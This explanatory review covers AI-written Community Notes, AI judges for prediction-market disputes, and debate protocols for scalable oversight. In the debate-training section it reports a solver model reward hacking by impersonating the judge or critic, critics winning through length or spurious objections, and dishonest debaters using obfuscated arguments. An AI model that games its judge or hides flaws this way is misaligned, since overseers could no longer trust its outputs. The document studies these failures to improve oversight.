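The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI writers produced 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Among notes that raters approved or rejected, the median time from submission to that decision was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

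AI writers choose from posts that other users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, so the two groups weren't writing about the same posts. About 17.6% of the human notes also argued that a post was *not* misleading, which AI writers cannot do. Leaving those notes out makes little difference, because X displayed at most 10.8% of the remaining human notes, but the choice of posts could matter more.

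Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer that used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write, and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332. X displayed a larger share of the human notes (18.02%) than of the AI notes (13.07%).

The AI writer's main disadvantage was its late start, since it had to wait for users to flag a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22. This gap can decide whether a note is displayed, because the display formula treats every note as if it started with about nine neutral ratings. If two notes each exceed their predicted ratings by an average of 0.5, the one with 51 ratings scores about 0.43 and passes the 0.40 threshold,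 while the one with 22 scores about 0.36 and fails.

Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71.0% of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time and rated the human note higher 13.2% of the time. The AI writer used 2025 models, and newer ones may have a larger advantage.

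### Accuracy or approval

Raters might prefer AI notes because they are more accurate or only because they are more pleasing. The reasons raters gave suggest that the AI notes' advantage comes mostly from their sources and tone. Among people who had criticisms of a note, similar shares marked the AI notes (24.0%) and the human notes (22.6%) as incorrect, but fewer called the AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). People who liked a note were more likely to praise its sources if an AI system had written it (58.2% against 51.2%).

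Good sources are a reason to expect a note to be accurate, though even a reliable newspaper may not support the claim that the note attributes to it. The AI notes also received fewer critical ratings, so fewer people probably thought they were wrong. But raters can only report the errors they notice, and they are least likely to notice errors in a persuasive note.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) suggests that raters miss some errors. Its automated checker marked as incorrect about 14.0% of the health notes that raters had found helpful. The researchers concluded that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. However, the checker was an AI system and may have marked some of those notes incorrect by mistake. The doctors who audited vaccine notes found far fewer errors.

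Raters also reject accurate notes. In the R Street Institute's data, raters said no note was needed in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their AI writer, which sometimes took jokes and opinions literally.

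Training an AI system on ratings could raise approval of its notes while making the displayed notes less accurate. Suppose the system drafts 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate. Raters approve 60% of the accurate notes and 30% of the inaccurate ones, so X displays 570 notes, 30 of them wrong. After more training, the system still drafts 900 accurate notes out of 1,000, but every note is more appealing, and raters approve 80% of the accurate ones and 70% of the inaccurate ones. X now displays 790 notes, 70 of them wrong. The display rate has risen from 57% to 79%, and the share of displayed notes that are wrong has risen from 5.3% to 8.9%.

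X's own AI system, the Community Writer, selects strongly for notes that raters will like. It drafts up to three notes with each of two models, one of which X trained on what people had previously found helpful. From each model's drafts, it keeps the one that a program predicts raters will like best, then discards any that seem unlikely to succeed. One of its filters does bear on accuracy, because it compares screenshots of the cited pages with the post's images or video. Miller and colleagues report how often the system's notes succeed, how quickly it writes them and how many ratings they use, but not whether experts found them accurate.

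As fewer writers produce more of the Community Notes, each writer's errors matter more. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes published by a single bot since September 1 of that year. By May 2026, Indicator found, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of displayed notes. In June, X's Community Writer alone accounted for 52%. It uses several accounts, so some of those eight contributors were probably X's own. If one model gets a fact wrong, it could repeat the error in hundreds of notes, whereas different human writers are less likely to all make the same mistake. Researchers could measure this risk by asking experts to check a random sample of displayed AI and human notes on the same posts, without telling them which were which.

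### More notes than raters can handle

AI writers have increased the number of corrections that readers see. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes, human and AI together, rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. But every note still needs human ratings, and 54% of the notes without a clear result have fewer than ten ratings, the practical minimum for display.

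X gets more displayed notes per rating from AI writers than from human ones. The R Street Institute calculated that people supplied 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed, compared with 908 for each human one. It also counted 7,040 AI notes that had received too few ratings and estimated that 6,193 of them would appear if enough people rated them.

That estimate is probably much too high, because it assumes that the waiting notes would succeed as often as notes that raters had clearly approved or rejected. The institute's figures imply that about 15,500 other AI notes got no result because their support was too one-sided. If those are included, X displayed only about 26% of fully reviewed AI notes. At that rate, rating all 7,040 waiting notes would add about 1,800 to those displayed.

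X tries to predict which notes will succeed so that raters don't use their time on the rest. The Community Writer skips posts that seem unlikely to get a displayed note. In its largest feed of flagged posts, this filter keeps 17.1% of posts. Before filtering, the feed included 73.4% of all posts on which a human note succeeded, and afterward it included 55.8%. Another program monitors early ratings and can delete a note after as few as three.

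These filters save raters' time, but they also reproduce the gaps in raters' coverage. A false post is less likely to get a displayed note if few people see it or if it divides the two camps. An AI writer that learns this will stop trying to correct such posts. Coverage of the hardest claims could then fall while the writer's success rate rises.

Asking people to help write the notes doesn't solve the problem. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. Ratings generally improved with revision, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X displayed a smaller share of Collaborative Notes than of notes by people or AI systems working alone, and the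 researchers identified a shortage of ratings as a major cause. Each accepted revision counts as a new note, so it presumably has to start collecting ratings again.

It is too early to tell whether AI writers are driving people away. Indicator found that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% in 2025, but AI systems wrote too few notes that year to explain much of the decline. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw those notes, found them helpful and decided not to write their own. But some contributors may never have seen the post, and others may have stopped competing with a faster writer.

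The R Street Institute suggests adding AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than a person's. This would ease the shortage, but it would give up part of the human control that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. AI raters trained on past human ratings could also repeat people's mistakes.

### AI models as judges of Polymarket disputes

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could do the job of UMA's voters. They gave five models with web search the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that had since settled. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result on 232 contracts, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well, while a version of GPT-4o built for search matched 71.43%.

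These figures measure agreement with UMA, whose voters often have money at stake and can be wrong. Suppose every contract had only two possible outcomes and UMA settled 90% of them correctly. A model that agreed with UMA 89.58% of the time could be right on anywhere from 79.6% of the contracts, if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, to 99.6%, if it avoided them all. In disputes about wording, it may be unclear what a correct answer would be.

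If most of the disputed contracts settled as "No", a model could also score well by answering "No" every time, without reading anything.

Later web pages could have revealed the answers too. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but the search tool did not enforce this. A model looking up Zelenskyy's suit could easily find an article about how the contract had settled, and might not be able to ignore it. Some outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. A stricter test would use saved copies of web pages from before each vote, and contracts that settled after the models' training ended.

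The models were much worse at predicting disputes from a contract's rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, but it flagged only 34% of the disputed contracts, along with about 20% of the others. Traders dispute so few Polymarket contracts that fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be correct in practice, so an oracle couldn't use it to decide which contracts needed extra attention.

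### Three models and a vote

Several models might correct one another's errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a May 2026 thesis by Tarun Kota of Yale, tested this on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a competitor of Polymarket. Three models received the same web pages, up to ten per question, and each gave an answer, its reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1. The thesis tested one version of the system in which the models voted independently and another in which they read one another's reasons and could change their answers before voting.

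| Method | Share matching Kalshi's result |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Independent majority vote | 82.93% |
| Independent vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.11% |

Voting helped very little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Each model was right about 82% of the time, so a majority of the three would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

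Kota blames the poor result after discussion on confident but mistaken models that persuaded the others, but the thesis's figures don't support this. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers; 45 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 43 did the reverse, a net loss of two answers. The system with discussion got about 80 fewer questions right than the independent majority vote, so nearly all of the gap must have another cause. Even when all three models agreed before any discussion, they were right only 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% for unanimous answers in the independent system. The two systems used different prompts, which may be the reason. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether discussion helps or harms. Unlike AI debate, it also didn't assign the models opposing sides or use a separate judge.

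Several of the mistakes came from treating missing evidence as evidence for "No". One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level during 2025. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts. All three models answered "No" because no page reported that the index had passed that level. In effect, they put the burden of proof on "Yes" when they should have answered that the evidence was insufficient. Kota reports that UMA's own experimental bot can avoid this by answering "Too Early" when it lacks evidence.

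The thesis proposes referring uncertain questions to people. The system would settle a question itself only if all three models gave the same answer and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91. Both conditions held for 563 questions (47%), and the models matched Kalshi's result on 97.87% of them. People would decide the other 626.

Disagreement was a useful warning sign, since the majority was right only 57.82% of the time when the models split two to one. But more than half of the majority's errors, 114 out of 203, came on questions where all three models agreed. Requiring high confidence as well as agreement caught all but 12 of those 114 errors. However, Kota calculated the confidence cutoff from the same questions used to test it, so the rule needs checking on new ones. The study also used Kalshi's decisions as the correct answers, and the search allowed pages published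 up to a day after a question's resolution date, so some pages may have reported Kalshi's decision.

The models' majority was right on 69.5% of the other 626 questions, so people would have to do better than that to justify the extra cost and delay of referring those questions to them. The thesis didn't measure how well people would answer them.

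## Debate protocols: what happens to a claim nobody contests

AI debate assigns an opponent to challenge claims, so a claim that goes uncontested there should be more likely to be true than one that goes uncontested on a Wikipedia page with few editors. But a long argument may contain thousands of claims, and the opponent can contest only a few of them. Debate protocols therefore need a rule for the rest, and researchers have proposed quite different ones since 2018.

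### Following one branch

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrated recursive debate with a counting problem. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 1,024. The right answer is 172, but one AI system, usually called Alice, claims 173. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and she says 97 for the lower half and 76 for the upper. Her opponent, Bob, knows that 97 is right, so he contests the upper half. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks the part with the wrong count, and they continue until a single number is left. If Alice's extra prime is 1,007, the judge only has to confirm that 1,007 is 19 × 53.

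This takes ten rounds. By the end, the judge has added up a few pairs of counts and checked one number. The other 1,023 numbers are in the parts of the range that Bob did not contest. If the last number had been prime, as Alice said, she would have won and all her unchecked counts would have stood. In every round, the protocol therefore treats the count Bob does not contest as conceded.

Irving and colleagues make this explicit in another game, in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice describes the colour of a pixel and Bob doesn't use his turn to prove her wrong, Irving and colleagues call this "an admission that Alice is telling the truth".

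In competitive debating, judges penalise a team for leaving an argument unanswered. In a debate protocol where Bob can win by exposing one flaw, he can ignore every other claim, true or false, without penalty. But if he contests the wrong point, the false claims he ignored go unrefuted.

How much we can trust an uncontested claim therefore depends on how well Bob chooses what to contest. Suppose a false claim rests on one false subclaim, which rests on another, and so on for five levels. If Bob picks the false subclaim with probability 0.9 at each level, independently of his other choices, he reaches the last one with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the other 41% of debates, he contests something true at some point, and after that Alice can win without telling another lie. To expose 90% of such claims, Bob would have to choose correctly about 98% of the time at each level.

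In the earlier formula for the value of silence, *d* would be 0.59. If the judge never rejects a true claim, a win for Alice multiplies the odds that she is right by 1/0.41, or about 2.4. Holding the debate three times would raise the detection rate to 93% if Bob's mistakes were independent, but the same model would probably make the same mistake again.

### The 2018 result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues also proved that debate can, in principle, settle very hard questions before a weak judge. Let *H* be the judge, a fast procedure that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if Alice wins. If only Alice speaks, she can win whenever some statement *x*₀ makes *H*(*q*, *x*₀) equal 1. Computer scientists call the problems a judge can settle this way NP. Their solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that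 survives every possible reply. In a longer debate, she can force a win if

there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, statements of this form cover the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge who reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally.

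To play optimally, Bob must know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, so he must in effect count the primes himself. For numbers of up to *n* binary digits, the best method the paper cites takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is about 10³⁰ when *n* is 200. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and left the question of whether debate works in practice to experiments.

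*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the computation the honest debater needs. In its protocols, the honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, which gives up the main advantage of following a single branch.

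### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

They also give a recipe for making one. Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that the small-town bridge opened in 1911. Bob knows that it opened in 1913. Alice picks some fact that neither of them knows, such as whether the engineer was in town in 1911, and makes two claims:

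1. The engineer was in town in 1911.
2. Either the engineer was not in town in 1911, or the bridge opened that year.

Together these imply that the bridge opened in 1911. Since it didn't, exactly one of them is false, but neither Bob nor Alice can tell which without knowing where the engineer was. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new unknown fact each time. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it by guessing.

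A similar problem arises with large numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime without finding its factors. If Alice insists that the number is prime, she can claim that it has no factor below some value and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make debate fail in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that his own proof is easy to check. In the physics debates, they found no such difference that would help a judge tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

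Assigning an opponent rules out two of Warnock's explanations for silence, that nobody read the claim and that nobody cared. Obfuscated arguments add an explanation he didn't list, that the opponent knows something is wrong but can't say where the error is.

The judge can't solve this by moving the burden of proof. If Bob must name the faulty step, Alice wins with an obfuscated argument. If Bob only has to say there is probably an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob can say the same about any long, correct argument. Honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two of them for their physics problems, and each had around 30 claims with less than half the argument filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the smallest claims, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

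They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to turn up any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be either fairly small or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Both newer protocols build on the idea of robustness.

### Making Alice find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what Bob has to do. He no longer chooses which subclaim to contest. A round of their protocol, in the version they revised in July 2026, goes as follows:

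1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and it becomes the next claim. She also says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low.

After the last round, human judgment decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice earns a reward in each round and Bob loses the same amount. On average the reward is

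*w* × *s* × (*p*_new − *p*_old).

Here *p*_old is the probability Bob gave the claim in the previous round, and *p*_new is the probability implied by his figures for its subclaims. *s* is +1 if Alice said *p*_old was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. In the last round, *p*_new is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* grows each round so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover what she lost earlier. If Bob gave a claim 90% and his figures for its subclaims imply 70%, Alice earns 0.2*w* for saying 90% was too high.

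Now suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for its conclusion to hold, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can still defeat the argument by saying that the conclusion is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is therefore 90% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing by comparing them. She also earns nothing on average if she picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low and sends it to the judge, because she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time.

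Alice now has to show that Bob's doubts are misplaced. If nobody can locate an error, Bob wins, whereas under the older protocol Alice won if Bob couldn't find the error.

A dishonest Bob could give exactly the same figures when all ten subclaims are true. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice could earn very little for correcting him. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are spread among the subclaims. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

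For example, suppose a conclusion is true if at least five of nine studies support it, and six do. The conclusion fails only if at least two of the six are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong studies among the six is 6ε, so the chance of two or more being wrong can't exceed 6ε/2, or 3ε. This argument has ρ = 3. If only five studies supported the conclusion, one error would be enough and ρ would be 5. If the conclusion needed all nine, ρ would be 9.

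If an honest Alice has a stable argument and gives true answers to every subclaim, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. If Bob plays well, a dishonest Alice can expect at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. When ρ is 3 and *d* is 4, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/243, and a dishonest Alice who is right half the time can expect at most 1/486 plus η. The limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff is an average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right result on any particular one.

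A claim also fails by default if Alice cannot find a stable argument for it, even if the claim is true, because the protocol cannot distinguish a fragile argument for a true claim from a fragile argument for a false one. In the terms used for Community Notes, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have accepted lower coverage to protect precision.

Their proof is less informative about how Bob would learn to play well. It shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing than Alice, but the procedure that constructs him requires the true answers in advance. The bound on his computing also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. An actual system might need much less computing, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

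### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob checks the argument's fragility, ρ, and if it is above a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues from there. The debate ends with a single claim, which human judgment settles, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

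Bob picks subclaims with unequal probabilities, based on weights. Each weight is zero or more, and any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. Within those limits, he makes the total weight of all the subclaims as small as possible. This minimum, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals ρ. For the nine studies, Bob gives a weight of ½ to each of the six that Alice says support the conclusion and zero to the others. Any two of the six then have a total weight of 1, and all nine studies have a total weight of 3.

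He chooses each subclaim with probability equal to its share of the total weight, so each of the six studies has a one in six chance. If the conclusion is false, at least two of the six must be wrong, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/3. In general, the chance of picking a wrong subclaim is at least 1/ρ per level, or at least 1/ρ^*d* over *d* levels.

If every claim in a four-level debate has this structure, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 claims at the bottom, and Bob exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/3⁴, or 1/81. In the worst case, a single win for Alice is therefore very weak evidence, multiplying the odds that she is right by only 81/80. Repeating the debate 186 times would expose a false conclusion with a probability of at least 90%, and would require checking at most 186 of the 6,561 claims.

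Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. To be right with probability 1 − ε, where ε is here the overall chance of error, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgment at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* times. For ρ = 3 and *d* = 4, ρ^*d* is 81, so being right 90% of the time takes at least 0.8 × 81, or 65, consultations. With fewer, they could too often miss a set of errors that changes the conclusion. If every claim needed all nine of its subclaims, ρ^*d* would be 6,561, the same as the number of claims at the bottom, so random checking would save very little.

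In this protocol, Bob's silence about a subclaim is not evidence of whether he believes it, because he chooses at random which subclaims to check. The evidence comes from repeated checks, as in an audit. Alice must still offer an argument with some margin for error, and a fragile argument loses by default. But Bob no longer needs to know which subclaims are false or even suspicious, only how they support the conclusion.

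The guarantees are also stronger. They apply to each question separately, so Alice can't offset a lie about a dangerous question with honesty on easy ones. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best probabilities depend on how Alice behaves, so developers would have to keep retraining him as she changed. Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to be easier to train.

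### What the proofs leave open

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples from the original report on obfuscated arguments. The new protocol handles the same class of arguments, so it has the same limitation. Barnes thought that honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

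Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but the judge needs a way to tell whether the evidence is independent. An argument would look stable if it counted nine newspapers repeating one misprint as nine independent sources.

Both protocols also assume that human judgment is correct at the last step of the argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, dropped that assumption, but only for a simpler procedure in which one AI system defends a claim and a person checks parts of it. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or if time runs out before enough checks have passed, so the burden of proof stays on the AI system. They point out that each extra check helps catch false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

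Judging errors could be a serious problem for a protocol that needs many repetitions. Suppose the judge is wrong about a random 1% of the small claims at the bottom. An honest Alice would then win all 186 debates only about 15% of the time (0.99¹⁸⁶). The judge could forgive a few losses, but an honest Alice would lose 1% of debates and a dishonest one might lose only 2.2%, so telling them apart reliably would take several hundred debates. If the judge's mistakes came from a fixed prejudice, repeating the debate would not remove them.

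Prover-estimator debate also needs evenly matched debaters. Irving wrote in the same discussion that Bob must know what Alice knows, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model. Two copies of one model might meet this condition. Random checking depends less on it because Bob doesn't have to judge the subclaims himself.

Finally, a proof that a debate protocol rewards honesty doesn't show that training will produce honesty. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

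Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not to model size. Their experiment can't establish that, because their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and they trained for just 120 rounds. They also trained the estimator to match the verdicts of a stronger AI system, a different reward from the one in the proof. Because their models couldn't split claims sensibly, the experiment is also a poor test of what happens when a model splits a claim deceptively.

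The experiment didn't include any deliberately hidden flaws either, so it leaves open whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments. Researchers could test this much as Magnus tested Wikipedia, by putting known errors into long arguments and measuring how often each protocol rejects those arguments. They would also need to include sound arguments of the same length, since a protocol that rejected everything would catch every error.

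## Experiments with AI debate: burdens, rebuttals and judges

The proofs about debate assume skilled debaters and reliable judges, but experiments can show what happens with ordinary people and existing AI models. Researchers usually pick questions with known answers, hold debates about them and count how often the judge is right.

### Human experts and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues ran 154 debates and 96 consultancies in which people argued about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

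This may be because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only about 60% of the time when a human consultant did. An opponent adds little if the judge can already spot the lie. Current models argue much better, so the GPT-4 result is mainly of historical interest.

The human result depended partly on hiding the story from the judges. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted it. If the judge can see all the evidence, an opponent has to help in some other way, such as by finding a mistake in the reasoning.

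### Training a model against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate on mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve the problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving at the task.

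In the simplest condition, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes was the solver's reward. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

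Without a critic, the solver learned to pretend to be the judge or the critic in comments it added to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers.

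The two-point gain is small and rests on only a few training runs. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when to stop. However, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and spent about half of each training batch on the critic, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. It explains less convincingly why the solver still wasn't impersonating the judge late in training.

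The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, though a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in so few words. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

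### Unproved theorems and the burden of proof

The judge's instructions in this experiment put the burden of proof on the solver. The solver could use standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If it cited a more advanced result without a complete proof, the judge was supposed to mark the solution incorrect, even if the critic never mentioned the citation. The instructions warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist. Wikipedia's verifiability policy also puts the burden on whoever makes the claim.

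The experiment can't show whether the rule helped, because the judge had the same rule with and without a critic. The rule might well help, since inventing a theorem is an easy way to fool a weak judge. It might also cause errors, because the judge was also told to decide solely on whether the final answer was correct. A solver that reached the right answer by citing a real but advanced theorem should win under that instruction but lose under the rule, and the researchers would count that loss as a mistake by the judge.

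Researchers could separate these effects by having the judge mark the same finished solutions with and without the rule. They would then need to train a solver under each version, because a solver allowed to cite anything during training may start inventing theorems.

The instructions also didn't specify who should win if the judge couldn't decide. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments that permitted draws, debate did no better than training without a critic, but they don't analyse why.

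### Dropped arguments and confident debaters

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) included a rule from competitive debating in their instructions to AI debaters: "Dropped arguments are considered conceded." Pairs drawn from ten models held 60 debates on six policy questions. Each debate had three rounds, and after each speech the models privately stated their chances of winning.

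Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50%. Instead, they averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with estimates of at least 75%. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50% to 57.1%. Telling models to consider how the opponent might win reduced the rise in confidence to about three points.

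Overconfidence could hurt a debater under a concession rule. A debater with limited space has to choose which arguments to answer, and if it underestimates the opponent's best one, it may concede that argument by accident. But Prasad and Nguyen didn't count dropped arguments, and they used the same rule in every debate, so their results don't show whether the rule affected the debaters' confidence or the quality of the verdicts.

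The researchers couldn't measure accuracy either, since the policy questions had no agreed answers. Their jury of six AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates and favoured the side opposing the proposal in 71.7%. Perhaps the judges put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a change, even though the questions assigned burdens to both sides. The opposing side may also have had the easier case.

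Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how training can change what a concession means. They told some critics to confirm a solution if it was correct. They told others never to suggest that a solution was correct, and to point the judge to its riskiest part if they found no error. Conceding reduced a critic's reward, and although critics often conceded early in training, they rarely did by the end, whichever instructions they had.

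In the formula for the value of silence, *a* is the rate at which a critic challenges true claims and *d* is the rate at which it challenges false ones. Both are high for a critic that objects to nearly everything. If it challenges 98% of wrong solutions and 95% of right ones, an objection multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by only 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. The judge learns almost nothing from the presence of an objection and has to examine its content.

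### One objection or a full exchange

A rebuttal lets the solver answer an objection before the judge rules. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether this extra turn improves verdicts. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The judge saw the problem and a proposed answer. In consultancy, the model that proposed the answer also defended it. Debate added a critic that could agree or disagree, so neither side had to argue for a claim it believed false.

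They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 60% of the answers are right, a judge who approves every answer has 60% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.375. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
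|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

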